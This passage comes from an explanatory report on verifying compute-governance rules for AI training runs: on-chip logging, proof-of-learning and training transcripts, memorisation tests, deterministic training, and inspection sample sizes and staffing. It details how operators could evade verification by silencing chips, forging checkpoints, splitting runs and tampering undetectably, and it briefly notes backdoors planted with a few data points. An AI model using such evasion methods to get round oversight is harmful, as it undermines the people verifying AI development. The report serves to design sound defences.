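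Scher and Thiergart call the broader approach "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In Baker and colleagues' version, each certificate states how much chip time it covers, so a missing certificate leaves some chip time unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could distort the figures by running chips faster than their rated speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a separate security processor for each AI chip, which could confirm that the chip was idle or offline, so that the operator could document downtime as well as work.

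### Clusters in which only some chips log

An operator might also remove the logging from only some chips. Baker and colleagues warn that chips without logging could exchange data with the logging chips without recording it, and that a compromised CPU could give a logging chip instructions that never reach the log. Suppose half of the 4,000 chips in the prohibited run don't log, either because the operator has altered them or because the rules exempt them. The logs would cover only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the operator could try to present the work as a lawful run of that size.

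The proposed remedy is for the chips to check one another. Before joining a cluster, each chip would have to present a certificate, signed by the inspector, showing that it runs the logging protocol. Alternatively, the CPU that manages the cluster could list every chip's identity in the record, so that additions and omissions would be visible. The chips would also need to make sure that an approved connection stayed with the same partner, either by encrypting their traffic or by periodically challenging each other again.

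Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's AI chips, would take 3 percent of an H100's computing power. Special-purpose circuits might reduce this. Chips could instead authenticate only a random part of the traffic, which would take a small fraction of that computing power.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip keep a running tally of the arithmetic done by every chip that could have influenced its data. The tally would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips, or 3 megabytes for the fleet in the example. If one chip later went offline or lost its log, its work would still appear in its partners' tallies.

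These checks work only if at least some chips in a cluster log. If none do, no chip will request a certificate, and the inspector will have to notice that the entire cluster is not logging.

### Counting the blanks

When chips take snapshots at random times, an inspector can calculate how likely a blank log is. At an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip that runs for 30 days has about a 5 percent chance of taking none, so an inspector can conclude very little from a single chip's blank log.

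If each chip has a 5% chance of being blank, the inspector should find about 50 blanks among 1,000 chips. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the count would usually fall between 36 and 64. Chance alone would produce 80 or more blanks only about three times in 100,000, so a count that high would be strong evidence that someone had suppressed the logging.

This test is sensitive enough for the example. If 4,000 of the 100,000 chips are silent for the month, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 40 of them, plus about 48 others that are blank by chance, for a total of about 88 blanks. If the inspector investigated whenever a sample had 70 or more blanks, it would catch this operator about 98 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in about one in 300 samples from honest operators. The inspector would then know which chips to examine physically, though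 not yet what the silent ones had been doing.

The operator could avoid extra blanks by silencing only chips that had already recorded something that month, but the total number of snapshots would still be too low. The whole fleet should record about 300,000 in 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 550. The prohibited run would remove about 11,600 of them, or 21 standard deviations, however the operator spread the work. In a sample of 1,000 chips, the same proportional shortfall would be only about two standard deviations, which is a good reason to collect hashes from every chip.

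Both tests assume that the entries are genuine, since an operator with stolen keys could fill the gaps with forgeries. They also require the inspector to know how long the chips were running. If all 1,000 chips in the sample had been off for five of the 30 days, the inspector should expect 82 blanks, so a count of 80 would not be evidence of missing entries. Accurate running times matter even more for slow violations. If the operator spread the prohibited run over a year, the fleet's total would still be six standard deviations too low, but the shortfall would be only 0.3 percent of the snapshots. An error of that size in the recorded running time would be enough to hide it.

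## How does a logged fingerprint lead back to a lawful training run?

Even if a hash is genuine and the log is complete, an inspector can't tell from the hash whether the training was legal. A shard from a medical model and a shard from a hacking tool are both long lists of numbers, and their hashes look equally random.

The operator therefore has to explain each logged shard with the training transcript that Shavit requires. The intermediate weights in the transcript come from checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights that the operator saves at intervals during training. An inspector who knew that a transcript was true could check it against the rules, but an operator that had broken the rules would supply a false one. The simplest lie would be that the shard was just the random numbers that a network starts with before training.

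*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The inspector therefore needs a cheaper check that is still hard to fool.

### Re-running selected segments

The usual starting point is a method that researchers developed for disputes over stolen models. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a model's owner to be able to prove that it had done the training. A thief may have the final weights but not the history that led to them. The owner saves a checkpoint every k training steps and records which data it used in between. A verifier then takes four steps:

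1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution that the owner claims to have used.
2. Choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, start from the earlier checkpoint and repeat the k training steps with the recorded data.
4. Accept the segment if the result is within a set distance of the later checkpoint.

Hardware noise makes repeated training come out slightly differently, so the verifier has to allow some distance between the results. This tolerance must be larger than the noise but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both using ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between independent models. When they repeated all 200 passes through the data without a break, it was 95.5 percent, even with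 the same starting weights and data order. The method therefore works only on short segments.

Short segments also reduce the computation needed to check a run. If an operator saved a checkpoint every hour during a 30-day run, there would be 720 segments, and re-running 30 of them would take about 4 percent of the original computation. If a tenth of the segments were false and the inspector picked at random, 30 checks would find at least one false segment about 96 percent of the time. But if only one segment were false, the chance would be 4 percent, and one false segment can be enough for an operator to attach the beginning of a lawful run to the end of a prohibited one.

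More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation needed for each check but take more storage. Shavit's projections pair a run of about 10^25 FLOP with a model of 280 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, 720 checkpoints would take about 400 terabytes. The inspector also needs the running averages that most training software keeps for each weight, and storing these would add considerably to the total.

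### A better-informed forger

Jia and colleagues were guarding against a thief who had not seen the training and wanted to spend less on forging a history than honest training would cost. Shavit's operator is in a much stronger position because it carried out the real run and has the true transcript. It may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost, since a state might pay double to keep a prohibited model secret. Shavit calls this harder problem proof-of-training-transcript.

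The definition covers a pair of procedures, one for how the operator trains and reports and one for how the inspector checks. The inspector must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. A spoof is a transcript that differs from the true one by more than a set amount, either in its settings or in the number of data items that someone has added or removed. Two parameters then describe the quality of the protocol:

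- It is *J-efficient* if the inspector's check takes at most J units of computing time.
- It is *F-hard* if no method that takes less than F can produce spoofs that pass with probability above 1 − δ₂.

In a good protocol, checking takes little compute (J) and forging takes a lot (F). For the run of 10^25 FLOP, an F of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would deter few states, because the example fleet of 100,000 chips could do that much in just over two days. An F of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole fleet for 116 days. The forging would also be hard to hide, since the chips that did it would log snapshots that the operator would have to explain.

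The choice of δ₂ also matters, because at 0.05 a protocol could count as F-hard even if spoofs that took little compute passed half the time. Choi and colleagues set a clearer standard for a closely related problem, in which the operator has to prove only what data it used. They require the inspector to reject any feasible spoof at least half the time.

The inspector has only a shard to compare with the transcript, so an operator might try to invent the rest of the network. Shavit argues informally that this would not make forgery easier, because the invented layers would need a believable training history and would have to pass exactly the right signals to the shard's layers at every step.

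Shavit left a provably secure protocol to future work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as unsolved the easier problem of designing a proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate attack.

### How forgers beat the early checks

Jia and colleagues had argued from experiments that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged proofs that passed verification with significantly less work. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), some of whom had helped invent the method, re-examined that result in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the forgeries depended on lenient verification settings, which in one experiment let the weights be 10 percent off after 100 steps. A stricter verifier could have stopped these forgeries.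 But Fang and colleagues then developed others that worked across different settings and took only a fraction of the work the earlier ones did.

They traced the problem to two features of the check. The first was its tolerance for noise. Nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so a verifier cannot set the limit tightly enough to exclude every fake. The second was the rule for choosing segments. To save effort, the original verifier re-ran only the segments with the largest weight changes. A forger could predict this choice and steer the verifier towards segments that would pass.

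Fang and colleagues also explained why security is so hard to prove. A proof would have to show that someone who already has the final weights gains no shortcut to producing a valid training history. Whether that is true depends on open questions about how neural networks learn. No one had turned this particular gap into a practical attack.

*PoLO* (2025), a later proposal, does not re-run any training, so forgeries that exploit re-running do not work against it. The trainer embeds a watermark in the weights at each stage of training and derives each watermark from the previous stage. The verifier checks for the right watermark and tests the model's accuracy. However, the verifier does not check the training data, so the method suits an owner defending its property much better than an inspector who has to know what went into the model.

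### Committing in advance

Other defenses against the forgeries still rely on re-running training but limit what the operator can choose afterward. Shavit suggests that the chip log a hash of the settings and data when training begins. The operator does not yet know which weights the chip will record, so it cannot pick data that would appear to lead to them.

Shavit would also require operators to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known random-number generator, so that an inspector can regenerate them exactly. This prevents an operator from passing off a trained shard as a random starting point, or from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Developers often have a legitimate reason to start from an existing model. For those cases, Jia and colleagues propose a chain of proofs in which the earlier model also needs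 one.

Choi and colleagues tie the seed to the data. The operator hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes all the results together with a 32-bit number it chooses. This produces the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the operator later alters a single bit of one item, both change completely and no longer fit the checkpoints. The operator also can't tailor an item to push the weights in a particular direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that item.

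The 32-bit number lets an honest operator repeat an experiment with the same data. It also gives a forger about 4.3 billion orders to try, but that is a tiny fraction of all possible orders. Even 20 items can be arranged in more than 2 × 10^18 ways.

Commitment can also keep the trainer from knowing in advance which segments will be checked. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer puts the checkpoints from each pass through the data into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then picks segments at random, using a number that did not exist when the trainer published the root, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that the verifier did not pick, so it never has to store much more than one pass's checkpoints. An inspector of secret state projects would probably want the operator to keep them, in case someone later developed a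 better test.

Shavit sees that possibility as an advantage for inspectors. The operator must commit to a transcript without knowing every test it will face, and inspectors can build up a secret collection of tests, much as the IAEA does not disclose all its methods.

### Memorisation tests

Since spot checks usually miss an isolated false segment, the inspector also needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Choi and colleagues based such a test on a pattern they believe nobody had documented before. Just after a network has trained on a passage of text, it predicts that passage unusually well, but this advantage fades as training continues.

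An inspector can measure memorisation as the network's average prediction error on text held back from training, minus its error on the passage in question. If a transcript places a passage in segment 7, this number should jump between checkpoints 6 and 7. The inspector only has to run the network on a sample of the data, without any training.

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment of the data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. Published checkpoints from the Pythia family of language models had the same pattern, which was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. With a 1 percent sample of the data, the tests took 1.3 percent as much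 compute as the original training, or about 1,500 chip-days for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The researchers then simulated three kinds of false transcript. The first switched from one run to another halfway through. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the network after the join had no trace of the earlier data. Made-up checkpoints could smooth over the join well enough that the error on held-back text looked normal, but these checkpoints still failed the memorisation test because no training had produced them.

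Next, Choi and colleagues skipped some of the data listed in the transcript, as an operator might do if it falsely claimed to have included safety training. To estimate how much is missing, the inspector finds the memorisation jump that 10 percent of held-back passages fall below. If 5 percent of the supposed training passages fall below it, the operator can have skipped at most about half of them (5 divided by 10). Using this estimate, the researchers could distinguish honest segments even from those that left out only 5 percent of the data. The estimate gives only an upper limit, so the inspector would re-run a suspicious segment to confirm.

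The tests were much worse at detecting undeclared extra data, which is what matters most to an inspector looking for prohibited training. Checking for memorisation revealed nothing even when a segment contained 50 percent more data than the transcript listed, because an inspector cannot test for passages it has never seen. Extra training also tends to move the weights further, and this was visible with 50 percent more of the same kind of text, or with 5 percent more data if it was computer code. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all their tests.

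Liu and Sharma later said that the method detects added data poorly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The memorisation pattern also may not hold generally, since Choi and colleagues tested only language models and found it weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. The tests are useful for checking the broad outline of a run, but not for ruling out a small, carefully placed violation.

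### Why the same run gives different weights

Tolerating noise creates much of the room for forgery, and most of the noise comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

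An AI chip divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units. Different types of chip divide it differently, which can change how the result is rounded. Each training step builds on the rounded results of the last, so the differences grow. Standard software has settings that make results repeatable on one type of chip, but not across types.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the differences between chips' results by controlling the rounding. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer of the network. This usually eliminates the differences, because they affect only the last few digits. Occasionally, though, two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, when rounded to whole numbers, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3.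 The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way in close cases.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log was unnecessary, but the researchers could not predict which parts would be needed.

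An auditor who repeats the whole run in this way can also prove a violation to others. The auditor and trainer compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the search range each time, until they find the first checkpoint where they disagree. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 checkpoints, and a judge can then re-run just the disputed segment. A dishonest trainer could still choose its rounding directions to favour one of several slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves too little freedom to plant a specific backdoor, but they want more research on it.

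Newer work makes different chips produce identical results, so no rounding log is necessary. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs basic machine-learning operations in the same order on every kind of hardware. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They also standardised the random numbers, the treatment of values very close to zero, and the order of the data, which normally depends on how many chips are in use. Anyone can replay any step of the run on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits.

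Fixing the order of operations makes RepOps somewhat slower, but *CertiSum* (2026) suggests that exact training need not be slow. Its method produced identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips and with different ways of dividing the work among them. It used a 4-bit number format and was often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

On-chip logging would work much better if training runs could be repeated exactly. In Shavit's scheme, the operator has to store every logged shard because a repeated run would not reproduce its hash. If the results matched bit for bit, the inspector could recompute the shard from the nearest checkpoint and compare its hash directly with the log. The inspector would also no longer have to tolerate small differences, which a forger could use to hide changes.

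The inspector would still miss a violation in any step that nobody re-ran. Donaghy and colleagues deal with this by inviting many volunteers to check different steps. This works because they published all the data, but a company or government with secret data could not do the same. Baker and colleagues also warn that a program presented as training might just write in weights that the operator had prepared earlier. Such a program would give the same result every time, so re-running it would produce a perfect match even though it had not trained the model. To rule this out, the inspector would have to examine the code itself or, as Jia and colleagues require, accept only training algorithms from a known list.

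### Reinforcement learning

An operator can commit to its data in advance only if the data already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, so the data for each step depends on the weights at that moment. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to this case, and Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol. This gap is serious because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their leading models, and some of the rules Shavit has in mind would specifically limit it.

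Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large batches. The operator derives a new seed from each batch before training on it, which fixes the order within the batch. But the operator would know the current weights when it put the batch together, which the original scheme was meant to prevent.

Exact repetition may offer a better solution. The operator could commit to the tasks, the random seeds and the program that assigns rewards, all of which exist before the run. The inspector would start from a checkpoint, regenerate the model's attempts, score them and repeat the update, which would leave the operator little chance to slip in other data. This requires the software that generates the attempts to be as repeatable as the software that trains on them, and *CertiSum* lists matching the two as one use of its method. The approach would work best for tasks that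 a program can score, such as mathematics problems. The inspector could not regenerate human ratings or the results of a model's web searches, and would need other evidence that they were genuine.

A looser check tests whether the model could plausibly have written the text. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) considers networks in which many participants train a model together and some submit malicious examples. One of its defences calculates how likely the shared model is to generate each token. An inspector could use the same calculation to find text that came from somewhere else. But a model has many likely answers to most questions, so an operator could still generate a large number and keep only those that served its purpose.

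### Checking secrets in a trusted cluster

All of these checks need the operator's weights, data and code, so Shavit would run them in a trusted cluster, which would have no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the operator and inspector could oversee it together. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator reports the hashes from its chips' logs, along with hashes of the settings, the data and the checkpoints that explain them.
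2. The inspector chooses which segments to test and gives the relevant hashes to the cluster.
3. The operator loads the actual files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster re-runs each segment, takes the part of the resulting weights that corresponds to the logged shard, and measures how close the two are.
5. The cluster reports only "pass" or "fail". A failure leads to an investigation.

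If the transcript passes, the cluster can test whether the run was lawful, for instance by searching a random sample of the data or measuring the finished model's abilities. Scher and Thiergart note that an inspector can use a transcript to verify practically any property of a run. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle give the same assurance without a shared building, but they are far too slow for large models.

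A fairly small cluster could check a single run. Re-running 30 of the 720 segments and applying the memorisation tests to all of them would take about 6,300 chip-days, or 210 chips for a month. But if the example fleet spent the whole year on training and the inspector checked all of it this thoroughly, the cluster would need about 5,500 chips. The inspector could not save effort by ignoring small runs, because a shard does not show how large its run was. Shavit therefore requires transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, though the inspector can choose which ones to test closely.

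Shavit also expects that each type of AI chip might need its own trusted cluster, so that hardware differences do not distort the comparison. Methods that produce the same bits on every type of chip would make separate clusters unnecessary.

Jin and colleagues avoid a separate cluster by checking inside an enclave, a protected part of an ordinary processor owned by the company doing the training. They divide a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps, and the company records hashes of the values at the edges of every block. The customer later picks blocks at random, and the enclave recomputes them and returns only the results. Since a block contains only part of the model, it can fit in the enclave's limited memory. But this design assumes that the company cannot break into the enclave on its own machine, and a rival state would be reluctant to accept that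 assumption.

Even in a trusted cluster, the inspector and the operator disagree about whether the tests should be secret. The inspector wants them secret so that nobody can prepare for them. The operator wants to read any program before it runs on secret weights, since a long series of pass-or-fail answers could reveal the weights. The operator could review each test after committing to the training transcript but before the test runs. That would protect both sides the first time, but the operator would then know the test, so the inspector would need new tests for each inspection.

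## How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Everything so far relies on hashes that the chips report. Shavit thinks signed remote reports might be enough to deter most operators. But a state with its own hackers might extract the signing keys, so he also wants inspectors to examine some chips in person for the damage that such attacks usually leave.

They could not examine all of them. Fortunately, a large training run uses thousands of chips, and an inspector only has to find one.

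### What happens at an inspection

The inspector randomly chooses which chips to examine only after the operator has reported its hashed logs and transcripts. The operator must therefore commit to its account before it knows which parts the inspector will check.

Each inspection has three steps:

1. **Serial number.** Manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip. If it matches the one on the inspector's list, this is the right chip and the operator has not secretly resold it.
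2. **Logs.** The inspector reads the hashes from the chip and compares them with the operator's report.
3. **Signs of tampering.** The inspector looks for physical interference with the logging mechanisms, such as the one that makes the chip refuse unsigned firmware. Tamper-evident packaging would help, if its seals are reliable.

The inspector can travel to the data centre, which makes sense if it holds several of the chosen chips. Alternatively, the operator can send the chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage. Shavit expects operators that worry about spying to prefer to send the chips.

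Sending chips away for inspection may have become harder since Shavit wrote. He assumed they sit in servers that are easy to remove. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72, which cost roughly $3 million each. Taking one chip out could interrupt work on the others. Inspectors would also learn less from a whole rack than from 72 chips picked at random, because an operator would probably use entire racks for a training run. If one chip in a rack had no part in the run, the other 71 probably didn't either.

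The inspector also needs a strict rule for chips that the operator can't produce. A sample might include only two or three chips from a prohibited run (see the numbers below), so an operator could avoid detection by claiming that those chips had broken and been scrapped. A missing chip should therefore count as a failed inspection unless the operator can show its remains.

### Deriving the sample size

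Shavit's formula uses these symbols:

- **H** is the size of the run that the inspector wants to catch, in FLOP.
- **a** is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- **C** is the number of chips the operator has.
- **T** is the length of the run in days.
- **Tm** is the monitoring period in days. The inspector draws a new sample in each period.
- **f** is the average number of snapshots that a chip takes per day.
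- **p** is the probability with which the inspector wants to catch the run.
- **s** is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.

One chip can perform at most aT FLOP during the run, so the run needs at least H/(aT) chips. The probability that a randomly chosen chip was used in the run is therefore at least H/(aTC).

That chip must also have recorded a snapshot of the run. The chance that it recorded at least one during a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). If the run lasts for several periods, the chance is higher in the later ones, because old snapshots stay on the chip. The probability that a single pick finds evidence is therefore at least

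q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)).

A single pick misses with probability 1 − q. The inspector makes s picks in each of T/Tm periods, so all of them miss with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/Tm). This must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives

(s·T/Tm) × ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(1 − p).

Since ln(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

**s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm))) × Tm/T**

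For the fleet of 100,000 chips, H is 10^25, a is 8.64 × 10^19, T and Tm are both 30 days, f is 0.1 and p is 0.9. The run needs about 3,860 chips, or 3.86 percent of the fleet. About 95 percent of those will have a snapshot, so q is 3.67 percent. The formula gives s = 2.303/0.0373, or about 62 chips a month. On average, two or three of the 62 would have taken part in the run.

That is one chip in 1,600. A 50 percent chance of catching the run would require 19 inspections a month, and a 99 percent chance would require 124. The inspector might not need the larger sample, because the snapshots remain after the run ends. An operator that escaped detection in the first month would face another 90 percent chance of discovery the next month, as long as it still had the chips.

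When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and the formula simplifies to

s ≈ [−ln(1 − p) / (1 − e^(−f·Tm))] × (a·C·Tm/H).

The last part is the number of prohibited runs the whole fleet could complete in one monitoring period, which is about 26 in the example. The part in square brackets is 2.42 with Shavit's settings, so the inspector has to examine about 2.4 chips for every prohibited run the fleet could perform. The number of inspections depends mainly on the fleet's total computing power relative to the size of the run. Replacing the fleet with half as many chips, each twice as fast, would leave that number almost unchanged.

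Shavit's table appears to use this approximation instead of the full formula. For a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a fleet of 100,000 chips, the table lists 771 inspections a year, while the formula gives 758. The difference is proportionally larger for runs that would occupy much of the fleet. At 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the table lists 60 and the formula gives about 45. These errors are on the safe side because they lead to more inspections than necessary.

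### A guarantee for runs twice the size

The formula does not guarantee that the inspector will catch a run that barely exceeds H. If a rule allows training up to 10^25 FLOP, a snapshot taken before that point does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Only later snapshots can prove one, and a run that stops just past the limit has very few of them.

Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. The calculation above applies to the second H of computation, which produces the incriminating snapshots. With 62 inspections a month, the inspector has a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

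To get the same guarantee for runs of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector can set H at half that amount, which raises inspections to about 125 a month. Shavit suggests that the extra inspections may not be worthwhile. Research on scaling suggests that doubling the computation improves a model only modestly, so missing a violation of less than double the limit may have limited consequences. This argument is less convincing if a specific danger is expected to appear at the threshold.

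### When inspectors miss the tampering

The calculation so far assumes that no one has tampered with the chips' logs. If the operator instead tampered with every chip it used for the run, none of them would have a genuine snapshot, but the tampering itself would be evidence. If an inspection always detected tampering, the inspector would need 59 inspections a month, slightly fewer than before, because every chip in the run would now be incriminating.

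If an inspection detects tampering with probability d, each pick succeeds with probability d × H/(aTC):

| Chance that an inspection detects tampering | Inspections a month |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 59 |
| 50 percent | 119 |
| 10 percent | 596 |
| 1 percent | about 6,000 |

If examinations succeed only half the time, inspectors can compensate by doing about twice as many. Even a 10 percent detection rate would be workable for this fleet, requiring fewer than 20 inspections a day.

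However, this works only if the misses are independent. Examining more chips makes up for an inspector's occasional carelessness. But an operator that had found a way to tamper that inspectors didn't know how to detect would use it on every chip, and d would be zero however many chips they examined.

### Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

An operator that knew the formula might, for example, use fewer chips for longer, so that each pick is less likely to find one of them. But the run would then have to go undetected through more rounds of sampling.

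Shavit compared these two effects, assuming for simplicity that every chip in the run has a snapshot. Let b be the share of the fleet that the original run needs. If the operator uses 1/k as many chips for k times as long, the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks).

As k grows, this approaches 1 − e^(−bs), which is only slightly lower than the original probability. Shavit tried values of k up to 100 and b up to 20 percent, and the probability of detection never fell by as much as 5 percent. In the example, using 386 chips for 300 days would reduce the probability from 90 percent to 89.6 percent.

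Even that small benefit disappears at the actual snapshot rate. A chip that works on the run for one month has a 5 percent chance of having no snapshot, but a chip that works on it for ten months is almost certain to have one. With 62 inspections a month, inspectors would have an almost 91 percent chance of detecting the longer run, so the operator would spend nine extra months without lowering its chance of being caught.

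The opposite approach is to use more chips for less time and hope that most of them record nothing. Suppose the operator uses g times as many chips, each for T/g days. The number of chips with evidence is then proportional to

h(g) = g(1 − e^(−fT/g)).

Shavit proves that this increases with g, but the derivative printed in his proof is wrong. The correct derivative, writing x for fT/g, is

h′(g) = 1 − e^(−x) − x·e^(−x) = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x).

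For any positive x, e^x is greater than 1 + x, so (1 + x)e^(−x) is less than 1 and the derivative is positive. He is therefore right that spreading the run over more chips always makes detection more likely.

The run leaves about 11,600 snapshots whether it uses 3,860 chips or the entire fleet. With 3,860 chips, about 3,670 have at least one snapshot. Most have several, but the extra ones don't improve the inspector's chances of catching the run. If the operator uses the entire fleet for 28 hours, about 10,900 chips have at least one snapshot, and the usual 62 inspections would catch the run 99.9 percent of the time.

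### Runs split between operators

Splitting a run among several owners is a better strategy. Suppose a government orders ten companies, each with 100,000 chips, to contribute 386 chips each. An inspector who examined 62 chips at only one company would have about a 20 percent chance of finding evidence. Examining 62 chips at each of the ten companies would bring the chance back to 90 percent.

Shavit proposes treating all operators as one and sampling from their combined chips. Pooling chips this way also matters outside the international setting, because AI developers often rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer could split a training run across several of these companies without any of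 them knowing about the others' part.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is enough for about 450 training runs a month of 10^25 FLOP each, so catching one of them would require about 1,100 inspections a month across all the companies that rent chips to OpenAI.

### How many inspectors the world would need

At its largest scale, this approach would sample from every AI chip in the world. Shavit estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere, with 90 percent probability, within 30 days of its completion. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that this would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

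His assumptions were meant to describe a future several years away, but the world has probably already passed them. His ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would have the computing power of 30 million H100s. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that about 60 of the largest data centres, some still under construction, have the capacity of 12 million H100s. That is roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a worldwide total equivalent to about 44 million H100s.

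A rough check gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that total capacity is growing 2.6 times a year, according to its *AI chips* page. At that rate, the total would have been about 32 million in mid-2026 and would reach 52 million by the end of the year.

With 44 million H100-equivalents and the same threshold, Shavit's method requires about 336,000 inspections a year, which would take 336 inspectors. The range from 32 to 52 million would take 245 to 400 inspectors, which is still a small number for an international agency.

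But a run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer close to the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There may have been larger ones, since companies often do not disclose how much compute they used. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges them to publish this figure for each model.

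The size of the run makes an enormous difference to the staff required:

| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | H, in FLOP | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 10^25 | 232,000 | 232 |
| 44 million (2026) | 10^25 | 336,000 | 336 |
| 44 million (2026) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 13,400 | 13 |
| 44 million (2026) | 5 × 10^26 | 6,700 | 7 |

The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H, so the third row applies to a run as large as Grok 4's. About 13 inspectors could monitor the whole world for another run of that size.

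Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the two countries inspected each other for training runs of 10^25 FLOP, China would need about 240 inspectors in the United States, while the United States would need only about 34 in China. This is a political difficulty, because equal rules would give Chinese inspectors access to far more chips than American inspectors would get. Neutral inspection sites might make the imbalance easier to accept.

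The least certain number in these estimates is the 1,000 inspections per inspector a year, or about four chips per working day. Shavit gives no evidence for it beyond suggesting that a central site would help. If a proper search for tampering took a full day per chip, the number of inspectors needed would rise from 336 to about 1,340. Neither figure includes the people who would check training transcripts, arrange transport or maintain the register of chips.

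The number format used in training also matters. Shavit's H100 speed figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page, major AI companies now also train with 8-bit numbers, and halving the length of the numbers usually doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second. If a rule counted every operation equally, the same chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in half the time with 8-bit numbers, and inspectors would need to examine twice as many chips.

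Over time, the choice of threshold matters more than any of these details. If total computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the 336 inspectors will become about 2,300 in two years. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the threshold rose at that rate, the number of inspectors needed would fall by almost half each year. But inspectors would stop looking for runs that had been at the frontier only a year or two before, even though better algorithms would by then let an operator build a more capable model with the same computation.

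## What must the hardware guarantee, and who can vouch for it?

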